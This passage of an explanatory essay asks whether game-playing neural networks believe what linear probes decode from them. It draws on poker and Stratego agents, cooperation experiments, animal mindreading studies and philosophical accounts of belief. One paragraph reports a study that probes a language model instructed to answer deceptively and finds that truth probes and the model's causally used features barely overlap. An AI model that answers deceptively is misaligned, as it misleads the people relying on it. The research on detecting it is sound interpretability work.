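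Much of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order of the options. GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model, largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

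The 95% figure shows that the models played worse than the available information allowed, but it is weaker evidence that they held a belief and failed to act on it. The decoded belief in this comparison was the opponent's probability of choosing each action, the one fact that a probe on the raw record could predict nearly as well. A player who counted the opponent's past choices could therefore have made most of the same gains.

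Another result suggests that good play may not require the estimate. In one version, the opponent belonged to one of two types with different payoffs, and the type was very hard to decode with probes. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often here than in versions where the type was easier to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the payoffs and the record of play, without first representing the type. If so, they would resemble the poker player who follows a learned rule without estimating the hand.

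None of these experiments tests for bluffing, because the researchers steered estimates of the opponent, not of the model's own card. The effects in poker may be weak because the model makes little use of its estimate, or because its choices depend on a richer representation of which the probe's direction is only one part. Sobotka and colleagues leave open where the failure occurs.

### When an intervention changes nothing

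Steering can fail to change the action even when the network uses the decoded information, because the network may store that information twice. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a network that encodes a property identically in two neurons. A probe can reach perfect accuracy by reading one neuron while the network uses the other. Steering along the probe's direction then changes only the unused copy. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes the same problem in language models.

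Both papers propose training the probe with dropout, which randomly hides some of the activations. The probe then has to learn every copy of the information, so steering with it changes all of them. In Tucker and colleagues' experiment, steering an image classifier's activations to indicate whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised its accuracy from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary probe and to 54% with dropout. In the traffic experiment, dropout made no significant difference for most settings.

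The probe may also have found a direction that predicts the fact well but isn't the one the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

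Removing 16 features that ranked highly for their effect on both the probe and the model's answer reversed 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's output more than the shared features did. Features chosen for their effect on the answer would be expected to change it more, and the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, steering may change the probe's output a lot while barely affecting what the model uses.

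Removing a component may leave the action unchanged even if the network normally relies on it, because later components can partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues point to language models in which the amount of compensation varies with the input.

When an intervention doesn't change the action, one way to check it is to train additional probes that weren't used to make the edit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses such probes to measure whether an edit has fully changed the intended property and left other properties alone. If a new probe still decodes a jack after the experimenter has edited the representation to encode a king, the edit was incomplete, and the unchanged action is only weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the card information.

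A fair test also needs a decision where the original and altered estimates of the opponent's card would lead to different actions. In Kuhn poker, a second player with the king calls every bet, so changing its estimate should have no effect there, even if it relies on such estimates elsewhere.

### When an intervention changes the action for the wrong reason

An edit can also create activations that never occur in play, and the network's response to them may not be evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations for a king fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) both lie inside it, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (0.8, 0.8), which lies outside. With enough swaps,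 some results will fall outside the natural activations unless those activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

Such a state can produce exactly the action the experimenter predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) constructs a network of three neurons in which this happens. Adapted to cards, let $x$ be 1 for a jack and 3 for a king. The neurons and the output are

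$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron encodes the card but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third affects the output. With a jack, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

Suppose an experimenter now takes the direction that points equally along the first two neurons and replaces the jack's component in that direction with the king's. The activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, just as for a real king. This happens because the edit uses the variation in the disconnected first neuron to switch on the second, which is inactive in normal play. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the card to the output.

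Swapping the full values of the first two neurons exposes the error. Their values for a king are 3 and 0, so the activations become (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The paper also recommends removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which is zero for both cards, so the effect disappears.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in a real language model, an edit along one misleading direction reduced the measured preference between two answers by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer component changed it by only 8%. Having a larger effect than the full swap doesn't prove that a direction is misleading, because a direction the original researchers had validated did too. Checking the size of the edit isn't enough either, because a swap along a single direction changes the activations by no more than the natural difference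 between the two inputs.

In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets, so a network without memory or noise has only six activation patterns in each seat during normal play. Almost any steering vector risks producing a seventh that never occurs there. When the player holds a jack, it is safer to insert a complete state recorded with a king, but in a network with skip connections, later layers will still receive that state together with early activations that encode the jack. The bluffing policy never produces this combination in normal play, but the misreading policy does whenever it misreads a jack as a king.

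## Does bluffing show that a policy represents what its opponent believes?

A bluff targets another player's decision, so bluffing well might seem to require some grasp of that player's mind. The argument goes as follows.

1. A bluff works by giving the opponent a false belief about the hand.
2. The policy bluffs when this pays and refrains when it doesn't.
3. A policy can do that only if it represents what the opponent believes.

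If all this is right, a policy that bluffs well has a second-order belief.

A bluff in Kuhn poker doesn't quite give the opponent a false belief. Suppose the first player bets a jack in equilibrium. An opponent with the queen lowers the probability of the jack from 1/2 to 1/4, which is further from the truth in this hand but is the correct probability given the bet. An opponent with the king raises the probability to 1, because the first player never opens with a bet on the queen. So a first player with a complete second-order belief would think the opponent equally likely to give the jack a probability of 1/4 or 1.

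The first player's policy can learn when to bluff without representing why the opponent folds. With a hand that always loses, the value of betting depends only on how often the opponent folds. The policy can learn that value from wins and losses in training, and the value would be the same if the opponent were a lookup table that had no beliefs but folded equally often.

Psychologists faced the same problem with chimpanzees. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes a 1979 experiment in which a chimpanzee saw someone put food in one of two containers, both out of reach. A trainer then came in and searched whichever container the chimpanzee pointed to. Trainers dressed in green shared the food, while trainers dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point to the food for the green trainers and to the empty container for the white ones. Pointing to the empty container in front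 of a trainer in white led to food, so the chimpanzees could have learned to do it without intending to deceive anyone. The researchers who ran the experiment later accepted that the result was not evidence of an intention to deceive.

### When tracking the opponent's knowledge pays

The case for second-order beliefs is stronger when opponents differ in what they have seen. A Stratego player can learn that an opposing piece is a Scout by losing a Spy to it, or by watching it cross several squares in one move, which only Scouts can do. Either event should change several decisions by the Scout's owner, because the Scout can no longer pass for the 10 when chasing an 8, or for a Spy when approaching the opponent's 10.

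A policy could learn a separate link from each event to each decision. Or it could form one internal variable, "the opponent knows this piece", which every such event switches on and every such decision uses. With three events and three decisions, the policy needs nine links if they are separate and six if they go through the shared variable. With ten of each, it needs 100 or 20 respectively. The variable also helps with unfamiliar events, because once a new event switches it on, all the decisions change together. Heyes attributes this account of mindreading in animals to the psychologist Andrew Whiten, who calls the variable an *intervening variable*.

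Whether training on rewards produces such variables is an empirical question. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025) note in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* that most multi-agent learning methods treat the other agents as part of the environment. The designers therefore supply no explicit model of those agents, but one could still form during training.

### Goals and abilities decoded from cooperating agents

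In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues looked for representations of other agents' goals. Three agents moved around a plane with three landmarks. The rewards encouraged them to each cover a different landmark without colliding. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Each agent's network had two hidden layers and no memory.

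Matiisen and colleagues trained linear probes on each agent's activations to predict which landmark each of the other agents would occupy at the end. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time (chance was 33%). Probes on the second layer and on the raw observations were less accurate, and those on the agent's chosen actions stayed near chance. As they conclude, the first layer made the information easier to extract, but they report no probe of an untrained network, whose first layer might have done the same. They also didn't edit the activations, so the result doesn't show that an agent used the others' goals to choose its own.

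These results come from training that shuffled the order of the agents in every episode. Without the shuffling, each agent came to favour one landmark. In one run, agent 3 ended at landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its goal almost perfectly by always outputting landmark 3.

Matiisen and colleagues then paired each of these agents with two unfamiliar partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The table shows how often the group covered all three landmarks with these partners. With the agent's usual partners, the group covered all three 48% of the time.

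| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

An agent that used its partners' destinations to choose its own should have taken whichever landmark was left. These agents mostly succeeded when the free landmark was their favourite. Their good coordination with familiar partners had depended on settled habits. Shuffling partners made performance about equally good with familiar and unfamiliar ones, which fits the idea that varied partners encourage an agent to respond to what others are doing.

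Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested this idea more directly in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), using Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They trained model-free agents with memory alongside partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. Each agent could assign its partner either task. Linear probes on the agent's memory could not predict a new partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but their predictions became more accurate as the agent gained experience with the partner.

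The probes did best on agents trained with many partners they could control, worse on agents trained with one such partner, and worst on agents trained with many partners they could not control. The researchers conclude that agents model their partners when doing so helps them make decisions. Control may also have changed what the agents saw, since an agent that can move its partner between tasks can watch the partner do both. That would help explain why the probes did better on agents trained with a single partner than on agents without control, even though the single-partner agents never had to tell partners apart.

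In another experiment, the researchers replaced a partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered, and the agent gave the new partner the task that partner was better at. The agent's memory came to resemble its memory in episodes spent entirely with that kind of partner. The agent probably used what it had learned about the partner, but the researchers did not test this by editing its memory.

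A partner's speed is part of its behaviour, so representing it does not require a second-order belief, which is about how the partner sees the world. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave open whether agents like theirs could represent how others perceive them, as the argument from bluffing requires. Other recent work builds in estimates of partners rather than relying on them to emerge. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, trains a separate network on labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion.

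### Agents built with beliefs about beliefs

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built second-order beliefs into their agents. If $S$ is the state of the game and $H(i)$ is everything that agent $i$ has observed and done, the agent's beliefs about the state and about agent $j$'s beliefs are

$$B^0(i) = p(S \mid H(i)), \qquad B^1(i) = p(B^0(j) \mid H(i))$$

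They number the orders from zero, so their "first-order" belief $B^1$ is a second-order belief in the terms used here.

Learning these beliefs required information that a player never has during a game, so the researchers supplied the other players' full histories and a hand-crafted summary of the hidden state. To learn $B^1$, an agent ran its own belief network on another player's history to estimate what it would have believed in that player's place. It then learned to predict that estimate from its own observations alone.

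The prediction has to cover each belief the opponent might hold, not just the average. In the Kuhn example, the opponent gives the jack a probability of either 1/4 or 1. The average is 5/8, which the opponent believes in neither case. Moreno and colleagues show how this can matter in a game where one player must find out which of two doors hides a tiger. A growl reveals the door to that player, while a second player hears the growl but can't tell where it came from. After a growl, the second player should conclude that the first is certain of the tiger's location, without knowing which door it is. The first player's average probability for the left door is 1/2 whether or not the tiger growls, so the average doesn't capture this change.

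The second player therefore can't distinguish the two cases if it learns from single samples of the first player's belief. It can if it learns from $K$ samples of the same belief, because the chance that all of them name the left door is 1/2 after a growl and $(1/2)^K$ after silence. In the experiment, agents that learned from ten samples solved the game, while agents that learned from one failed.

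But the second player only had to guess whether the first would open a door or listen again. An ordinary policy that heard the growl could learn from rewards that the first player opens a door after a growl. The agents in the experiment failed because their policies received the sampled beliefs as input, and single samples had lost the relevant information.

Results from Moreno and colleagues' other game, Running with Scissors, are better evidence that the models are useful. Two players collect rocks, paper and scissors on a grid, and each does best by working out what the other is collecting and gathering whatever beats it. Agents with belief models earned more than model-free agents with the same architecture, and agents with $B^1$ earned more than agents with only $B^0$. The advantage of $B^1$ disappeared when its model learned from single samples. Those agents also had the other players'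 histories, so extra training data doesn't explain the advantage.

The model-free agents may still have had information about their opponents. They too had belief models attached, but training these models could not change the rest of the network, so the models worked as probes. Across the agents, more accurate predictions of the hidden state went with higher rewards. The researchers compared second-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs) only between the agents with $B^0$ and $B^1$, so whether a model-free agent can acquire them remains open. In this game, rewards alone didn't bring the model-free agent to the same level of play.

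### Changing only what the opponent has seen

A more discriminating test would hold the opponent's visible behaviour fixed and change only what the opponent knows. In Stratego, one could construct two games that reach the same position with the same recent moves by the opponent, who has seen the Scout's rank in only one of them. A policy that takes the opponent's knowledge into account should chase the 8 with the Scout only in the game where the Scout's rank is still hidden.

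DeepNash could pass this test without forming a second-order belief, because its input includes a table of the odds that the opponent could calculate for the rank of each DeepNash piece. Once the Scout's rank is public, the table lists it as certain. A policy could learn from rewards that chases fail when the entry has this value, much as the chimpanzees learned what to do in front of a white coat. The entry would also change if the Scout had revealed its rank by moving several squares at once, so even if DeepNash passed with different kinds of revelation, the designers' calculation might explain its success. A better test would use a policy trained without this table, because that policy would have to work out from the moves what the opponent has learned.

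Removing the table doesn't remove every cue. A policy can respond to a change in what its opponent knows only if its own observations reflect that change, and a rule linking those observations directly to the action would produce the same behaviour.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest experiment to this test. They adapted a test in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. Their agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. The best version ate the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and avoided it in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't have eaten it. In three of the four versions, linear probes could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food, and decoding became easier in deeper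 layers.

The agent's input included the direction the dominant was facing, and there were no obstacles, so the agent only had to learn that food in front of the dominant was bad. The dominant never acted, and it did not need to perceive or believe anything, because the simulator calculated what was in the dominant's field of view and set the reward accordingly. Labash and colleagues call the skill "level 0" perspective taking because the agent needed extensive training on this one task, while children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training.

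### The same dispute about animals

In *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling…*, Penn and Povinelli (2007), two of the leading sceptics about mindreading in animals, raise essentially the same objection to the chimpanzee experiments that applies to the Stratego test. A chimpanzee that avoids food when a rival watched someone hide it may understand that the rival knows where the food is, or it may have learned that rivals who were visible at the time tend to get the food.

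According to *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, the psychologists Josep Call and Michael Tomasello think chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but perhaps don't understand false beliefs. In a later study, great apes passed a false-belief test based on where they looked, as Bugnyar (2017) discusses in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*.

Heyes doubts that "behaviour reading" is a useful alternative, because anyone can invent a rule about behaviour to fit any result. She prefers alternatives based on what is known about learning, and transfer tests that change the cue after training. In one such test, chimpanzees had learned to trust a person who had been in the room when the food was hidden, rather than one who had not. The experimenters then kept both people in the room but put a bag over one's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees more often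 chose the person who could see. But they chose at chance in the first five trials, so they had probably learned a new cue during the test.

In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tried to remove the familiar cues. Ravens first learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person had hidden in the next room. Later, nine ravens hid food of their own while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from that room, with the peephole open and the windows covered. They finished hiding the food faster and returned to improve the hiding places less often than when they heard raven sounds with the peephole closed. They had behaved similarly when other ravens could watch them through an open window.

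The ravens couldn't have followed a rival's gaze, because no rival was visible, but they might have treated an open peephole as a small open window. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that the two situations look very different, and that the ravens were afraid of the peepholes at first. But the ravens as a group didn't choose hiding places outside the peephole's view, which suggests that they had a limited grasp of what a rival could see. A similar experiment with dogs had a negative result, published as *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*.

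A version of the raven test would suit a poker policy. Suppose Kuhn poker had a red token that lets its holder see the other player's card. In training, only the policy gets the red token. Its opponents hold tokens of other colours that do nothing, so the network learns to process their tokens. In the test, an opponent gets the red token. A policy with a jack should then stop betting, because an opponent who sees the jack won't fold a queen. Merely repeating what it did when it held the red token wouldn't make it stop, because a policy that can see a queen opposite its jack has good reason to bet.

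The chimpanzees apparently learned a new cue during the test, which a frozen network can't do, and researchers would have a complete record of the network's training. But if the network kept betting, it might only have failed to connect the token in the opponent's hand with the one it had used itself.

Even a policy that passed the test might represent only that the opponent has seen the card. Heyes describes a proposal by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly that such "minimal" mindreading tracks what others have encountered, without representing beliefs as such. The second-order belief in Kuhn poker is more detailed, since it distinguishes an opponent who gives the jack a probability of 1/4 from one who is certain of it. Representing that difference earns a policy more reward only if the difference changes what the opponent will do and the policy can use that change.

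## Is information that can be decoded but is not used a belief?

A network can encode an accurate estimate of the opponent's card and still bet exactly as it would without that estimate. Arguably, such a network doesn't believe what a probe decodes from it.

1. A belief is a state fit to guide action.
2. The decoded state does not guide the agent's actions.
3. So the decoded state is not a belief.

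This argument has a gap, because a state can be capable of guiding action without actually guiding any. A woman's belief about her mother's maiden name affects almost nothing she does until a bank asks for it. The conclusion follows only if the decoded state *couldn't* guide the agent's actions, which is much harder to establish. Philosophers also disagree about the first premise.

Brains, like artificial networks, also contain information that can be decoded but is not used. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

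### Four cases

Four small players show where accounts of belief differ.

- *The lookup table* stores a row of action probabilities for each card and betting history in Kuhn poker. Does it believe that its jack is a weak card?
- *The idle estimate* belongs to a network from which a linear probe reads the correct odds on the opponent's card. Changing those odds alters nothing else in the network. Does the network believe that the opponent probably holds the king?
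- *The misread jack* is a hand in which the misreading policy encodes a jack in its early layers and a king in its later ones, and bets. Which card does it believe it holds?
- *The rarely used estimate* resembles the idle one, except that it affects the network's decision in one hand out of 1,000.

### Does a belief have to guide action?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as regarding something as true. Neither definition mentions action, but regarding something as true takes more than containing the information. The program that deals the cards stores both hands, but few people would say it therefore has beliefs about them. One possibility is that the information must also guide action.

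A thought experiment by the philosopher Galen Strawson challenges this suggestion. His "weather watchers" have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can't act on them. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, replies that the weather watchers would still feel things and draw conclusions, and that their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour. Without those feelings and conclusions, he says, there would be no reason to think they believed anything.

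Like a weather watcher, a poker network might use information to draw conclusions but not to act. For example, its estimate of the opponent's card might change its prediction of how much it will win but not its bets. The first premise should therefore allow for states that affect an agent's conclusions, not only those that affect its actions. An idle estimate still wouldn't qualify as a belief, because it affects neither.

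Some philosophers would reject even the broader premise. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to store a representation of it. Schwitzgebel notes in a later article that this view is largely neutral about how far the stored contents guide behaviour. A representationalist could therefore count the unused estimate as a belief, but would first have to explain why it is a representation and not just a trace that a probe can exploit.

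### When a state represents something

Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if (1) the state carries information about the feature, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and (4) the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances wouldn't disrupt it.

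Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker's route depends on the information about the streets but not on the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is also using it, but that use doesn't depend on its information about streets.

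Like the ink, the idle estimate carries information, but no behaviour depends on it. Yetman doesn't claim that all four conditions are necessary, so a state that fails one of them could still be a representation. He also takes no position on whether representations in language models amount to beliefs.

The milk example helps with the misread jack, which the early layers encode as a jack and the later layers as a king. If an experimenter replaced the early "jack" with a queen, the later layers would encode a queen, because the policy reads queens correctly, and the policy wouldn't bet. So the early state influences the bet even when the policy misreads the card, but the resulting bet suits a king. If the experimenter holds the later state at "king" and changes only the early one, the policy still bets. An action is based on the information that the card is a jack only if changing the state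 that encodes this information changes the action in a way that fits it.

In most jack hands, the early state leads to play that fits a jack. In the misread hand, both states can therefore count as representations, the early one correct and the later one mistaken.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation in a language model. The requirements are matters of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

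*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions the system should be able to answer. True beliefs can help explain why the system performs well. But accuracy alone isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

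*Coherence* requires that beliefs be roughly consistent with one another and obey the rules of probability. A poker probe can meet part of this requirement whatever the network encodes, because a softmax makes its probabilities add up to one. A more demanding test would use two separately trained probes, one for the opponent's card and one for whether that card beats the agent's own. If the agent holds the queen and the first probe gives the king a 75% probability, the second should give a 75% probability that the opponent's card is higher.

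*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work across different topics. In poker, a probe trained on hands where the agent acts first should also work on hands where it acts second. Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for this requirement, which is that researchers couldn't do much with a representation they had to find again for every question.

*Use* requires that the system tend to use the representation in a role appropriate for belief. One sign of this is that the system generally performs better when true beliefs replace false ones. This sign would be missing in Kuhn poker at $a = 1/3$, where the policy loses one chip on average against an equilibrium opponent whether it bets or checks with the jack. Correcting the misread jack makes it check instead of bet, so an experimenter would have to look at the policy's action rather than its average payoff.

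The idle estimate could meet the first three requirements almost perfectly and fail the fourth completely. Herrmann and Levinstein think that any representation of belief should guide behaviour, so the estimate would barely count as a belief, if at all. The misread jack counts as a false belief because the later state guides the bet and is accurate enough overall, with errors in one deal out of nine. The lookup table's row label is accurate and affects the table's actions, but the table doesn't rank the cards, so there is little reason to say it believes the jack is weak.

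### States that guide action without being beliefs

A state can also affect what someone thinks and does without being a belief. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) discusses experiments in which Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to be in front of or behind the rest. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers couldn't report it.

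Stich calls such states *subdoxastic*, meaning that they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. Unlike subdoxastic states, ordinary beliefs are normally accessible to consciousness and can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new conclusion. Suppose a speaker's language system stores a grammatical rule, and the speaker believes that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule isn't available for that inference.

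Gilbert Harman took the opposite view. He argued that perceivers use the stimulation of their retinas as data for inference, which is some reason to say that they believe the data. Stich accepts that inference may begin that early, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. By Harman's reasoning, the later "king" in the misread hand is plausibly a belief, because the network computes its bet from it. For Stich, whether it is a belief would depend on what else the network could infer from it.

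That is hard to test in Kuhn poker because the network has little else to reason about. None of the four cases clearly contains a belief by Stich's standard. The rarely used estimate looks especially like a subdoxastic state, since it affects only a narrow range of decisions. A better test would use an agent for a larger game and check whether its estimate of a card affects its calls, bet sizes and predictions about later rounds, including in combinations it never met in training.

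A state can also be consciously accessible without being available for wide inference. A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a grammatical rule holds but can't draw the conclusion about Chomsky. If conscious access decides whether a state is a belief, probes and interventions alone can't show whether a poker network has beliefs.

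### Looking to patterns of behaviour

For Schwitzgebel, believing that there is beer in the fridge means having enough of the dispositions people associate with that belief, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprised to find none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. Once all the dispositions are known, there is no further fact about an inner record to discover. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls this a "superficial" account, in contrast to "deep" accounts that identify belief with whatever causes the dispositions. On a superficial account, a probe can provide only indirect evidence of belief.

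A missing behaviour doesn't always count against a belief. A man who keeps quiet about his beer because speaking would set off a bomb still believes that he has some. In other cases, there is no definite answer to whether someone has a belief. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. He considers her in between believing and not believing that her son smokes it.

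In the misread hand, the policy has the dispositions of a player with a king. No record of ordinary play at $a = 1/3$ shows this, but dispositions include what the policy would do in positions it never reaches. An experimenter could replace the policy's bet with a check and then have the opponent bet. If training covered that position, the misreading policy should call, whereas the bluffing policy and the lookup table should fold. The case would be more like Geraldine's if the network also had an output that correctly reported the jack.

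The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account also starts from behaviour. An observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system, assumes it acts rationally, and predicts what it will do. The system has those beliefs if such predictions work well enough. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, draws on Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*. A pattern in data is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance.

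In Kuhn poker, a list of the first player's action probabilities has only six rows. The description "it knows its card and wants chips" is shorter, but doesn't specify how often to bet the jack. Attributing beliefs to the lookup table therefore helps an observer little, and the same is true of the bluffing policy, which behaves identically. Freeborn's own account can distinguish the table from the policy, because it depends on whether a system contains an internal model that captures real regularities. A system that has only memorised its data has no such model, and so lacks systematic understanding.

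A complete table isn't feasible in Stratego, so a strong policy must rely on a more compact description of the game. The policy could still consist of rules that involve no estimate of the hidden pieces.

### Defining belief as what a probe can read

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe can recover when the model chooses its action. Under this definition, an estimate can count as a belief even if the model doesn't use it. They say that such a belief need not match what philosophers call a belief.

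They put accuracy first because a card game fixes the true value of every hidden card, whereas researchers who probe for belief in everyday sentences often lack the right answers and need other criteria. The definition also separates how well a model infers hidden facts from how well it acts on them.

One objection is that the probe may capture only part of a richer representation that guides the action. Sobotka and colleagues answer that an accurate estimate was still easily available to the model, and that failing to use it is what they mean by a gap between belief and action. This answer is consistent, but it makes the gap less striking than it sounds. A model with this gap has only played worse than its internal information allowed, whereas a person who doesn't act on their beliefs goes against their own judgement.

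The definition also counts decodable information as a belief when the policy doesn't use it. A linear probe can turn the lookup table's row label into the correct odds on the opponent's card, so the table has an accurate belief by this standard. In the misread hand, the later state alone suggests that the card is probably a king. If a connection that skips layers also delivers the early "jack", the most accurate estimate is a jack, even though the policy is betting as if the card were a king.

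### How the accounts judge the four cases

Only Sobotka and colleagues discuss poker, so the other verdicts are applications of each account.

| Account | Lookup table believes its jack is weak? | Idle estimate is a belief? | Card believed in the misread hand | Rarely used estimate is a belief? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | To a low degree | Barely, if at all | King | To some degree |
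| Yetman (representation only) | No | Probably not | Represents a jack early, a king later | Yes, if the behaviour is robust |
| Stich | No | No | No clear belief | No, its role is too narrow |
| Schwitzgebel | Mostly no | No | King | Depends on why its use is rare |
| Dennett | As much as the bluffing policy does | No | King, if unreached positions count | Yes, if it improves predictions |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Probably a king, or a jack if the early copy survives | Yes |

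Apart from the stipulated definition, the accounts largely agree about the idle estimate. They disagree much more about the rarely used estimate, and an experimenter may not know which of the two a network contains.

### Unused or unusable?

The strongest reply to the argument is that "unused" always means unused in the situations that someone tested. An estimate that seems unused in those situations may affect the policy's action in others, and if it does, the second premise is false.

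Random testing can easily miss an estimate's effect on play if that effect is rare. If an estimate matters in one hand out of 1,000, a test on 1,000 random hands has a 37% chance of including no such hands. Even if the experimenter finds no effect in 1,000 hands, the estimate could plausibly matter in up to about three hands per 1,000. An experimenter can avoid this problem in Kuhn poker by testing every situation, but that is impossible in Stratego.

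The network's weights can provide evidence that random hands don't. Freeborn describes the most common kind of unit in neural networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let $e$ be 1 if the network's estimate favours the king and 0 if not, and let $s$ be 1 in some rare situation and 0 in all others. Suppose that one unit computes

$$h = \max(0,\ e + s - 1)$$

and that the network subtracts $w \cdot h$ from its score for calling. In ordinary hands $s = 0$, so $h = 0$ whatever the estimate is, and editing the estimate changes nothing. In the rare situation $s = 1$, so $h = e$, and the estimate affects the call unless $w$ is zero. Ordinary hands look the same whether $w$ is zero or large, but anyone who inspects the weights can see the difference.

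If $w$ is zero and the estimate has no other route to the output, the estimate is unusable, because no input can make it affect the action unless the weights change. If $w$ isn't zero, the estimate is unused in ordinary hands but might affect the action in others. Large networks usually have some route from any internal state to the output, so inspecting the weights will seldom settle the question. The experimenter can then search for inputs on which editing the estimate changes the action, instead of sampling hands at random. The experimenter can also disable the components that normally guide the decision and edit the estimate again, in case it serves as a backup.

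Retraining the network gives weaker evidence than giving a frozen network a new input. If the later layers learn to use the estimate during retraining, the information was available, but the original network may have had no way to use it. Stich draws a similar distinction in discussing an experiment by E. H. Hess, in which men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when retouching had enlarged her pupils, though they generally couldn't say what had changed. Asking such a man about the pupils might make him notice them, and Stich thinks the question would then help to create a new belief, whereas asking someone for their mother's maiden name brings out a belief they already had. Retraining could likewise create a use for the estimate, while a new input to a frozen network, like the question about the name, tests what is already there.

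*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) also defines one kind of consciousness by availability. A state is conscious in this sense if it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, whether or not anything uses it. By analogy, an estimate could be a belief if it is available to the network without any change to the network.

Even so, it matters why a network rarely uses an estimate. A second player who holds the king should call every bet, so the network loses nothing by ignoring the odds on the opponent's card in that hand. If 999 hands out of 1,000 are like this, a network that uses its estimate only in the other hand is using it wherever it helps. But if the estimate would have changed the best action in hundreds of the hands where the network ignored it, the network is closer to what Schwitzgebel calls modularised believing. His example is a driver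 who knows how far to turn the wheel to enter her driveway but can't put it into words.

So the reply weakens the argument against belief without giving evidence that the estimate is one. Training can leave traces of facts that don't matter for good play, and if a thorough search finds no use for an estimate, it may be such a trace.

### What "the agent knew" can mean

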